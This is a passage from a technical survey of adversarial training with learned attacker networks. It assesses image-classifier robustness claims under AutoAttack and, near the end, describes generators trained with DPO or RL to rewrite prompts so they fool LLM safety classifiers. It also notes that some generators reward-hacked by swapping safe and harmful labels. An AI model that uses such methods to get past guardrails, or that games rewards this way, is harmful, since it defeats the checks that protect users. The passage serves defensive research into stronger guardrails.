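AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and runs a separate search toward each of nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. The targeted version beat the untargeted version with five random restarts on 35 of the 36 classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Like targeting, restarts help because a single search can get stuck at a poor local maximum. If every attack in AutoAttack fails on an image, that image has been through about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 gradient-free queries.

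Gradient-free and transfer attacks serve mainly as a check, since a white-box attack that loses to either one has failed.

An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it, because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. Xiong and Hsieh instead report the lowest accuracy under any single attack as their worst case, which is always at least as high as the accuracy counted this way.

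Finally, the tester should adapt an attack to the defense. Most schemes with attacker networks give the tester little to adapt to, because they discard the attacker after training and keep only an ordinary classifier. The main exceptions are schemes that train the classifier to keep its internal features stable. The natural attack on those classifiers moves an image's features toward those of another class.

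PGD-based tests overestimate the robustness of classifiers that were trained on PGD attacks. *One Stone, Two Birds* therefore tests its adversarially trained baselines with AutoAttack.

 A PGD test can therefore flatter the baseline when its rival trained against an attacker network.

### Why the jointly trained attacker can't be the test

The classifier is trained to resist the attacker network, so high accuracy against that network mostly confirms that the training worked. If the attacker is outdated or can't represent some kinds of perturbation, the test misses the same attacks that the training missed. Hamm and Mehra's CIFAR-10 classifier is the extreme case, with an error rate of 23.9% under AttNet and 73.1% under FGSM.

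The error is much smaller when the attacker receives the gradient. This table compares each CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under its own kind of attacker with its lowest accuracy under PGD-100 or Carlini-Wagner:

| Classifier | Own attacker | PGD-100 or Carlini-Wagner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient-fed, WRN-34-10 | 49.68% | 47.72% | 2.0 points |
| Two-step gradient-fed, WRN-34-10 | 52.71% | 52.12% | 0.6 points |
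| L2L-DA, VGG-16 | 36.27% | 34.27% | 2.0 points |
| L2L-DA, wide residual network | 47.16% | 44.19% | 3.0 points |
| Recurrent optimizer, VGG-16 | 43.21% | 42.89% | 0.3 points |
| Recurrent optimizer, wide residual network | 46.23% | 45.98% | 0.3 points |

The first two rows come from Jiang and colleagues, and the rest from Xiong and Hsieh. The recurrent optimizer is a good attack by this measure, but only the PGD-100 run shows this. An overstatement of two or three points is as large as most of the gains reported for these methods over PGD training.

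### What masked gradients look like in the results

Four classifiers that Croce and Hein tested show the difference between a weak classifier and one with misleading gradients. Feature scattering perturbs a whole batch at once to move its internal features. Adversarial interpolation perturbs each image according to how closely its features resemble those of a second image. Neither uses an attacker network, but two of the learned-attacker schemes borrow from them. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

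| Training method | Reported by its authors | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| L2L-DA | 37.40% | 37.76% | 34.96% | 35.50% | 44.33% | 34.95% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |

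For PGD training, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other, and Square Attack is clearly weaker. L2L-DA shows nearly the same pattern at lower accuracy, so its gradients seem sound and the classifier is simply less robust.

In the last two rows, by contrast, changing the loss lowers accuracy by 27 and 34 points, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy more than the cross-entropy attack does. More steps on the same loss would not have revealed this. On the interpolation classifier, accuracy under untargeted DLR was 49.40%, so the new loss accounts for about two thirds of the drop and targeting for the rest.

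### Robustness-via-Synthesis, attack by attack

Baytaş and Deb train their noise-fed generator with the same optimal-transport distance as feature scattering, and their results have some of the same warning signs. They compare their classifier with one trained on 7-step PGD:

| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
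| CIFAR-10 | Generator | 94.17% | 79.99% | 65.24% | 57.50% | 48.62% | 41.21% | 27.54% |
| | PGD | 87.25% | 62.64% | 47.33% | 45.91% | 45.29% | 46.99% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Generator | 76.32% | 51.63% | 49.15% | 48.16% | 45.79% | 40.60% | 38.25% |
| | PGD | 59.78% | 32.70% | 23.49% | 22.78% | 22.44% | 23.05% | 22.87% |
| SVHN | Generator | 95.50% | 80.37% | 67.13% | 60.53% | 53.98% | 54.21% | 46.33% |
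| | PGD | 90.74% | 64.50% | 44.23% | 41.38% | 40.37% | 42.46% | 41.60% |

On CIFAR-10, the generator-trained classifier is more accurate than the PGD-trained classifier by 17 points under FGSM, 12 under PGD-20 and 3 under PGD-100, but 19 points less accurate under the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack. The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy stays near 46% under PGD-20, PGD-100 and Carlini-Wagner, because 20 steps find almost all the adversarial examples that 100 steps find.

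The generator-trained classifier's accuracy fell 14 points, to 27.54%, when the Carlini-Wagner attack went from 20 to 100 steps, and a longer run might well lower it further. Baytaş and Deb did not use AutoAttack. They describe the Carlini-Wagner attack as limiting straight-line distance, but the PGD-trained classifier's nearly constant accuracy suggests that the attack used the same maximum-norm budget as the others.

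They also report that their classifier holds up much better than one trained with PGD under PGD-20 at budgets as large as 20/255. That can't be real robustness, because every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 20/255. Accuracy at the larger budget is therefore at most 27.54%, whatever PGD-20 finds.

The transfer attacks support the same conclusion. PGD-20 perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network left the generator-trained classifier with 71.11% accuracy, and 7-step PGD with white-box access to the classifier left it with 69.02%, only two points lower. For the classifier of Mądry and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 86.0% and 50.0%, a difference of 36 points.

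Training against one generator didn't provide much protection against another. AdvGAN, which trains a generator to attack a finished classifier, reduced the generator-trained classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 72.44%. The PGD-trained classifier kept 84.98% under the same attack, even though its clean accuracy was lower. On CIFAR-100, the defended classifier's accuracy was 52.19% against an AdvGAN generator transferred from an ordinary network and 54.52% against one trained directly on the defended classifier. A transfer attack that lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack is a symptom of gradient masking, although a two-point difference could also be chance variation between two trained generators.

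The generator-trained classifier still leads on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, by 15 and 5 points, under the longest Carlini-Wagner attack. Its 38.25% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is hard to believe, though. The best LAS-AT classifier, a larger network, kept only 31.92% under AutoAttack. Feature scattering kept 60.60% on CIFAR-10 under the same 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 36.64% under AutoAttack.

### The slim attacker and the robustness checklist

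Jiang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the one-step version of "slim", their small downsampling attacker. Its accuracy was 53.02% under PGD-20 but 42.72% under Carlini-Wagner. This gap is far larger than normal for PGD training, where Xiong and Hsieh found accuracies under the two losses within two points of each other. The corresponding CIFAR-100 classifier had 26.58% accuracy under FGSM and 27.37% under PGD-20. The single-step attack was slightly stronger than the twenty-step one, which is another symptom of masking.

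The full-resolution attackers produced classifiers without these signs. Jiang and colleagues check for each of the masking symptoms described by Athalye and colleagues, and go through a longer list of common testing mistakes. They report that PGD gets stronger with more steps and larger budgets, and that accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls to zero when the budget is large enough. Many papers from the same period omit these useful checks.

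Some of the other tests are weaker than they look. The only gradient-free one is a search over random perturbations, which almost any adversarially trained classifier would pass. Square Attack, a stronger gradient-free attack, uses only 5,000 queries but chooses each one based on earlier results. It reduced the accuracy of the classifier of Mądry and colleagues from 87.14% to 53.10%.

The PGD test starts within 0.0001 of the original image, so repeated runs would start at nearly the same point. With steps of 0.003 and a budget of 0.031, a pixel takes 11 steps to reach its limit. If it moves in the wrong direction, the remaining nine steps of PGD-20 aren't enough to return it to its original value. This may partly explain why 100 steps lowered the one-step classifier's accuracy by another 3.5 points.

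The transfer test covers classifiers trained with the slim attacker, not the full-resolution ones in the main results. The two-step slim classifier has 87.10% accuracy under one transfer attack, but only 75.36% on clean images in the white-box results. A perturbation meant to cause errors is unlikely to raise accuracy by about 12 points, so the two figures probably come from different training runs. If so, comparing the white-box and transfer results can't establish that white-box attacks are stronger than transfer attacks on the same classifier.

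Jiang and colleagues count their own attacker as an adaptive attack, but it was trained alongside the classifier. A new attacker trained against the frozen classifier would have been a harder test.

### The 79% result with adversarial interpolation

Jiang and colleagues report their highest robust accuracy when they combine the one-step attacker with adversarial interpolation. The attacker then receives the gradient of a feature similarity instead of the loss gradient, and the classifier trains on softened labels that depend on a second, randomly chosen image. On CIFAR-10, if the two images belong to different classes, the correct class gets a weight of about 0.56, the second image's class gets zero, and the other eight get about 0.06 each.

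| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 90.43% | 75.33% | 67.84% | 64.79% | 61.69% |
| Interpolation with attacker network | 91.65% | 80.87% | 79.20% | 74.88% | 73.46% |

Adding the attacker network helps under every attack, and the advantage grows from 6 to 12 points as the attacks get stronger. Taken at face value, this is a large improvement on the 52.12% that the two-step attacker reached without interpolation.

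AutoAttack makes that reading doubtful. Under it, adversarial interpolation alone scored 36.45%, below the 44.04% of the original PGD-trained classifier, although it had been reported to score 68.7% under a 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack. This result doesn't directly measure the combination, which is a different classifier trained with a different attack, and the attacker network could in principle have repaired the weakness. But the combination keeps the softened labels and the feature objective, and neither of the attacks used to test it targeted each wrong class separately. Until someone tests the combination with such an attack, the 79.20% shouldn't count as evidence for learned attackers.

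### Retraining L2L-DA

L2L-DA is the only method here that a competing group retrained with its authors' code and also the only one that Croce and Hein tested. Xiong and Hsieh used the recommended settings, trained each classifier five times and reported the lowest accuracy:

| Dataset and classifier | Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner | Lowest under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
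| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | PGD | 81.11% | 42.32% | 40.75% | 42.26% | 40.75% |
| | L2L-DA | 77.47% | 35.49% | 34.27% | 35.31% | 34.27% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | PGD | 86.28% | 46.64% | 45.13% | 46.64% | 45.13% |
| | L2L-DA | 85.30% | 45.47% | 44.35% | 44.19% | 44.19% |
| MNIST, small network | PGD | 99.17% | 94.89% | 94.28% | 98.38% | 94.28% |
| | L2L-DA | 98.76% | 94.73% | 93.22% | 97.69% | 93.16% |

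L2L-DA did worse than PGD training in all three comparisons, both on clean images and under attack. It also did worse under transfer attacks on VGG-16, with 60.32% accuracy against perturbations from a PGD-trained network, compared with 62.57% for PGD training. These results weaken the case for using L2L-DA instead of PGD training, though they don't contradict the original paper's comparison with earlier generators.

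The retraining may be somewhat unfair to L2L-DA, because the recommended settings come from code that trains a ResNet-20 and may not suit VGG-16. That could explain why the gap is 6.5 points on VGG-16 and only 0.9 on the wide residual network.

AutoAttack lowered the original L2L-DA classifiers' accuracy from 37.40% to 34.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.61% to 87.99% on MNIST. The gradient-free Square Attack caused nearly all of the MNIST drop, lowering accuracy to 88.00%, while no gradient attack lowered it below 93.56%. Gradient attacks are weak against many MNIST classifiers at this budget. Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network 2 points further than gradient attacks did, compared with more than 5 points further for L2L-DA. The MNIST figures in the table above don't include a gradient-free attack, so they are probably several points too high.

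### Methods with AutoAttack results

The networks that choose attack settings have the best test record. Both LAS-AT and A² raised accuracy under AutoAttack in every published comparison with their baselines, and the size of the gain under two different attacks shows how much of it is specific to PGD. These are the gains in percentage points on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10:

| Training objective | LAS-AT: PGD-20 | LAS-AT: AutoAttack | A²: PGD-20 | A²: AutoAttack |
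|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| TRADES | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| MART | – | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| AWP | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Most of the gains shrink under AutoAttack, but none disappears. A² keeps between 56% and 76% of its gain, so Xu and colleagues are right that the method doesn't merely mask gradients. GAIRAT, a method in Jia and colleagues' comparison that gives different training images different weights, shows what masking would look like. It beat PGD training by 4 points under 50-step PGD but lost to it by 11 points under AutoAttack, 40.30% to 51.69%.

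AutoAttack results are also available for FGSM with a learned starting point. They support Jia and colleagues' claim that this method makes classifiers about as robust as PGD training does.

Dong and colleagues did not test their distribution-trained classifiers with AutoAttack, but their six attacks are a reasonable substitute. One of them, the feature attack, reduced the feature-scattering classifier's accuracy to 37.45%, less than a percentage point above its accuracy under AutoAttack. Attacks that exposed this weakness would probably have exposed a similar one in the distribution-trained classifiers. *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Le and colleagues, 2022) later used two of the distributional methods as baselines on ResNet-18 and included AutoAttack in its tests, but it did not cover the implicit version.

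RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lets readers compare these methods with other defenses. It listed more than 120 defenses by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each defense, it gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best-known robust accuracy, because other attacks sometimes find more errors than AutoAttack.

Jia and colleagues compared LAS-AT with the leading CIFAR-10 method at the time that used no extra training images. Using the same very large network, WRN-70-16, LAS-AT combined with AWP reached 57.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the leading method reached 57.20%. On CIFAR-100 with WRN-34-20, it reached 31.92% compared with 30.20%, and its clean accuracy was almost 5 points higher. The CIFAR-10 difference could be due to chance, but the learned attack strategy was at least competitive with the best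 methods available.

Later defenses have done much better than that. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) takes its adversarial training baselines from RobustBench. One of them, from 2021, kept 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WRN-28-10, a much smaller network. RobustBench methods can use additional real or generated images, so the gap doesn't mean that their training attacks are better, but it makes the interpolation combination's 73.46% and 79.20% look even less plausible.

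### The strongest held-out test for each design

The table lists the toughest published CIFAR-10 test for each design. "Not run" means the paper introducing the method has no AutoAttack result. Budgets are about 8/255, except AttNet's, which is probably slightly smaller.

| Design | Classifier | Strongest held-out test | Accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AT with AWP | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 55.52% | Run |
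| A² with TRADES | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 55.03% | Run |
| FGSM with learned start | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 51.17% | Run |
| L2L-DA | Original classifier | AutoAttack | 34.95% | Run by Croce and Hein |
| Amortized explicit distribution | WRN-28-10 | Six attacks combined | 50.04% | Not run |
| Amortized implicit distribution | WRN-28-10 | Six attacks combined | 49.81% | Not run |
| Recurrent optimizer with TRADES | Wide residual network | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 54.11% | Not run |
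| One-step attacker with interpolation | WRN-34-10 | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 73.46% | Not run |
| Two-step gradient-fed attacker | WRN-34-10 | PGD-100 | 52.12% | Not run |
| One-step gradient-fed attacker | WRN-34-10 | PGD-100 | 47.72% | Not run |
| Robustness-via-Synthesis | WRN-28-10 | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 27.54% | Not run |
| Wang and Yu's image-fed attacker | Wider classifier | PGD-10 | 49.55% | Not run |
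| Naive attacker | WRN-34-10 | PGD-20 | 0.01% | Not run |
| AttNet | Convolutional network | FGSM | 26.9% | Not run |

Accuracies from different tests aren't directly comparable, and the classifiers not tested with AutoAttack would probably score lower under it. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, ordinary PGD training scored about 3 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD. If the two-step gradient-fed classifier dropped as much from its PGD-100 accuracy, it would score about 49%, below the 52.19% that Pang and colleagues reached by tuning PGD training. TRADES classifiers score only about a point lower under AutoAttack than under the Carlini-Wagner attack. A similar drop would put the classifier trained with the recurrent optimizer at roughly 53%, close to the 53.80% that Pang and colleagues reached by retuning TRADES.

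## Learned attackers for corruptions, mixed threats and text

Learned attackers might be more useful for corruptions, mixed threats and text than elsewhere, because PGD is less suited to these settings. PGD works best when an attack can change every pixel slightly in any direction. Snow on a camera lens doesn't fit that description, and neither does an attacker who can choose among several perturbation budgets. Text has no pixel values to adjust.

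### Learned noise for corrupted images

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained classifiers to tolerate snow, blur, compression and similar corruptions. They tested mainly on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Gradient-based adversarial training works poorly against such corruptions. A ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, had 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C after ordinary training and 29.1% after free adversarial training. Part of the drop came from lower accuracy on clean images, but accuracy fell especially far on images with fog or altered contrast.

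Their method, adversarial noise training, uses an attacker network g that learns a distribution of random noise:

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(0,I)}\Big[\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+g_\phi(z))),y\big)\Big],\qquad \|g_\phi(z)\|_2=\epsilon$$

The vector z has one Gaussian random number for each pixel value. The generator has four convolutional layers and never receives the image. Each kernel covers a single pixel, so the generator can reshape the noise distribution but can't create patterns across pixels. The program then rescales the noise to a fixed Euclidean length ε. PGD has no direct counterpart here, because the constraint applies to the distribution as well as to each sample.

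Even with these limits, the learned noise was a much stronger attack than Gaussian noise. The median noise length needed to make an ordinary ResNet-50 fail was 16.2 for learned noise and 39.0 for Gaussian. On a 224×224 color image, these lengths correspond to typical changes of about 11 and 26 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

Joint training starts from a pretrained classifier. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from randomly chosen earlier generators. This replay keeps the classifier from forgetting old attacks. The program also pauses joint training at regular intervals to train a new generator from scratch against the current classifier, which guards against attacker collapse.

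| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise without replay | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| Learned noise with replay | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, neighboring pixels correlated | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix (random mixtures of image edits) | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

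The last column is the best test of unfamiliar corruptions, since ImageNet-C's noise corruptions resemble the training noise. Well-tuned Gaussian noise raises accuracy there by 4.8 points, and the learned attacker adds only 0.6 more. Without replay, the learned attacker does worse than Gaussian noise. Letting the attacker correlate neighboring pixels helps against snow but not overall.

Rusak and colleagues also trained four new generators against each finished classifier. The median length of the noise needed to cause an error rose from 15.7 after ordinary training to 31.8 after Gaussian-noise training and 95.4 after adversarial noise training. The classifier trained on adversarial noise was therefore robust to this whole class of noise, not just to the generators it had trained with. ImageNet-C is a different kind of test because it uses fixed corruptions and doesn't involve a search for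 the worst one for a given classifier.

Almost none of this robustness carried over to PGD. At a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel step, the classifier had 28.6% accuracy, compared with 28.1% after Gaussian-noise training. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) tested adversarial noise training on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255 and found 94.6% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

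### Several norms at once

Madaan and colleagues wanted one classifier to withstand attacks under three norms. On CIFAR-10, the budgets were 8/255 for the maximum norm, 128/255 for the Euclidean norm and 2000/255 for the sum of all absolute changes. PGD can search for attacks under each norm, but training on one norm gives little protection against some of the others. A classifier trained only on sum-norm attacks kept 80.7% accuracy under them but 0.0% under attacks in the other two norms. Training on all three attacks for every image took almost four times as long as training on maximum-norm PGD alone.

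To save time, Madaan and colleagues pick one of the three PGD attacks at random for each batch. They also add a generator that turns the image and a random vector into noise within the same budget as the chosen attack. Unlike an attacker network, the generator learns to lower the classifier's loss under attack.

Like LAS-AT, the program first updates a trial copy of the classifier by one step, here on the generated images x_aug. It then updates the generator's weights φ to reduce the copy's loss on the PGD images x_adv, where the hat marks the copy's weights:

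$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\alpha\nabla_\phi\,\text{loss}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)$$

The generator's weights affect the copy's loss because the generated images determine the trial update. The program can compute this effect by differentiating through the update, whereas LAS-AT has to estimate such effects from sampled strategies.

The actual classifier update minimizes the loss on the PGD images plus a weighted consistency loss:

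$$L_{\text{ac}}=\frac13\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{clean}}\|M)+D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{adv}}\|M)+D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{aug}}\|M)\Big]$$

The three p's are the classifier's output probabilities for the clean, PGD-perturbed and generated versions of an image, and M is their average. The loss is zero when all three are equal.

These are the CIFAR-10 results for a WRN-28-10. In the "all three" column, the classifier has to withstand the attacks in every norm:

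| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over norms | All three norms | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-norm PGD only | 86.8% | 41.9% | 25.6% | 4.5 |
| All attacks, average loss | 86.0% | 53.7% | 34.1% | 16.9 |
| All attacks, highest loss | 84.2% | 54.1% | 39.7% | 16.3 |
| One attack combining all norms | 82.7% | 53.6% | 42.7% | 16.7 |
| Random choice of attack | 86.6% | 54.6% | 35.0% | 5.5 |
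| Random choice, consistency loss, random noise | 80.3% | 55.4% | 40.6% | 6.8 |
| Random choice, consistency loss, learned noise | 81.7% | 57.2% | 41.4% | 8.4 |

The full method has the best average accuracy and takes half as long as training on every attack. However, the combined attack, a single search that covers all three norms at each step, gives higher accuracy when an example must withstand attacks in all three norms to count as correct. On SVHN, the two methods are nearly equal on that measure, at 34.2% and 34.1%, but the full method's clean accuracy is 11 points higher.

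The random-noise row is a useful control that Baytaş and Deb's experiments lacked. Replacing random noise with the generator's noise raises accuracy under all three norms by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The gain on SVHN is 3.1 points, which is more convincing. Most of the time saved comes from choosing attacks at random, and using the generator reduces the saving.

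PGD can be used to test these classifiers directly. Madaan and colleagues used PGD and AutoAttack for the maximum and Euclidean norms, and three other attacks for the sum norm. They also tested a spatial attack, absent from training, that rotates and shifts the image. Against it, the full method kept 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 52.5% to 54.3% of the classifiers trained on all three norms. On SVHN, it kept 65.0%, while the best of the others kept 58.7%. Including the spatial attack in training raised the full method's accuracy to 68.9% on CIFAR-10 and 83.0% on SVHN, so robustness to the three norms protected less well against this attack than training on it did.

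### Text generators against safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, also called guardrail models, label prompts to a language model as safe or unsafe. PGD is hard to apply to text because words are discrete, so a small gradient step from one word usually doesn't land on another. Text also has no obvious counterpart to ε, because changing one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A language model can propose fluent rewrites without gradient steps or a distance measure.

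DuoGuard, the system that Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trains an 8-billion-parameter generator alongside a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters. The generator receives a labeled prompt and writes eight new ones in a chosen language, which should keep the original label y. The reward for a new prompt x̃ is the classifier's loss:

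$$r(\tilde x)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$$

The reward for a prompt is 2.3 if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gives 90%. Deng and colleagues use these rewards to pair prompts that fooled the classifier with prompts that didn't. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the generator more likely to write prompts that fool the classifier, without passing a gradient through the text. They retrain the classifier from scratch in every round, on the original data plus the generated prompts that it misclassified.

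One round takes about 74 hours on hardware similar to NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, with 48 hours spent generating the text, 16 training the generator and 10 training the classifier. The attack therefore takes up most of the time, as it does with PGD.

### Keeping the labels correct

A generator can earn this reward without fooling the classifier by writing a harmless prompt when it was supposed to write a harmful one. The classifier correctly labels the prompt safe, the program counts that as an error, and the next round trains the classifier on the wrong label. Image attackers can rarely do this, because a small ε keeps the correct label the same. Text attackers need a separate check that each prompt's label is correct.

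In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) used the loss of a 300-million-parameter classifier as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter generator. The generator soon began to swap safe and unsafe content, which raised its reward. When the reinforcement learning was less constrained, its output collapsed into repeated symbols and filler.

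Deng and colleagues check labels with the original version of the generator, which rates each prompt's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Prompts meant to be safe must score at most 2, and those meant to be harmful at least 3. They also discard refusals and any prompt whose length differs from the original prompt's by more than 200 characters. A prompt that fools the classifier but fails the rating is never the preferred one in a DPO pair. The judge and the generator started as the same model, so they may misjudge the same prompts.

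Ilin and colleagues use several filters. One removes the 20% of examples with the highest loss, since many of these have wrong labels. Another takes a majority vote among language models. A third keeps only synthetic prompts whose internal representations are close to those of real examples. In a separate test on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, this third filter raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, from 55 to 77 out of 100. But filtering may also remove attacks that the classifier needs to learn from, since these can be unusual prompts with a high loss.

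CHILLGuard, a Chinese-language system modeled on DuoGuard, has a less strict safeguard during joint training. In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four language models vote on the labels in their initial dataset, with a fifth to break ties. During joint training, however, the original generator scores each rewrite for quality, which is not the same as checking its label. Some training pairs even rank a low-quality rewrite that fooled the classifier above a good one that didn't.

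### Results on outside data

The F1 score of Ilin and colleagues' classifier on ToxicChat fell as adversarial training went on. It was 68.6 before the classifier trained on any data from the generator, and 57.2 after they added 10,000 prompts from a generator fine-tuned on hard examples. It fell to 56.6 after one round of reinforcement learning against the classifier and 47.0 after a second. A measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff between safe and unsafe rose from 73.7 to 78.3 at first, so a badly placed cutoff explains some of the early drop in F1. By the end, that measure had also fallen, to 69.4.

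The first stage raised F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which was not one of the training sources, from 59.5 to 61.5, far below the best earlier score of 81.4. Ilin and colleagues suspect that this dataset covers kinds of harm missing from their training data. They don't report how the reinforcement learning rounds affected this score.

DuoGuard did better. In English, it averaged an F1 of 74.9 over six benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, a guardrail model 16 times its size. However, DuoGuard's initial data includes the training sets of two of those benchmarks, ToxicChat and BeaverTails. On the other four, the results are:

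| Benchmark | DuoGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | LlamaGuard3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |

DuoGuard averages 73.3 on these four, against 64.1 for LlamaGuard3, but without RTP-LX, LlamaGuard3 is 2 points ahead.

It is also unclear how much the game contributes, because Deng and colleagues don't test a generator with fixed weights. English makes up 81% of the initial data but only 13% of the first round's synthetic data, and the largest gains were in Spanish and German. Extra prompts in those languages might have helped even if the generator had never trained against the classifier.

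They prove that the two players converge to a Nash equilibrium if a parameter β is large enough. This parameter sets how strongly training holds the generator to its original behavior. The proof assumes that both players are unrestricted probability distributions that respond perfectly to each other. Its condition on β also depends on the probability of the generator's least likely text, which can't exceed one divided by the number of possible texts. β would therefore have to exceed the number of texts the generator could write, and at that value the generator would barely learn anything. The experiments used β = 0.01, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

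Yu and colleagues report an F1 of 89.8 on their own test set, about 12 points above the best competitor. The test set comes from the same data pipeline as the training set, so it may favor their classifier.

### Finding a substitute for PGD

A benchmark of fixed prompts is a weak substitute for PGD because the prompts weren't chosen to defeat the classifier under test. The score is therefore closer to clean accuracy than to robust accuracy. Models may also have trained on prompts from public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate model overall scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones. A better test would train a new generator against the finished classifier, as Rusak and colleagues did with their noise generators.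 Neither Deng and colleagues nor Ilin and colleagues did this.

Some 2026 projects have better controls. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), a rewritten prompt earns a reward only if it stays on topic and draws a harmful response from a target language model. The final evaluation uses a different classifier from the one that judges responses during training. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains a guard for AI agents and discards cases that its verifier can't judge. It also includes a control run with fixed attack strategies, which isolates the benefit of adapting them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests a self-updating guardrail on data kept out of its training pipeline and on reproductions of published attacks.

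*FORK* (2026) alternates four attacker updates with four guardrail updates and tests every attacker version against every guardrail version. Averaged over all the attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first guardrail update and to 32.7% after the second. But each time the attacker trained again, its success rate against the current guardrail rose, reaching 37.5%, 35.9% and 39.1% against the first three updated guardrails. The second attacker, rather than a later one, was the strongest against the third updated guardrail, which suggests that keeping old attackers is as useful for text as it was for image noise. These figures come from the training data, so they don't show how the guardrail would handle new cases.
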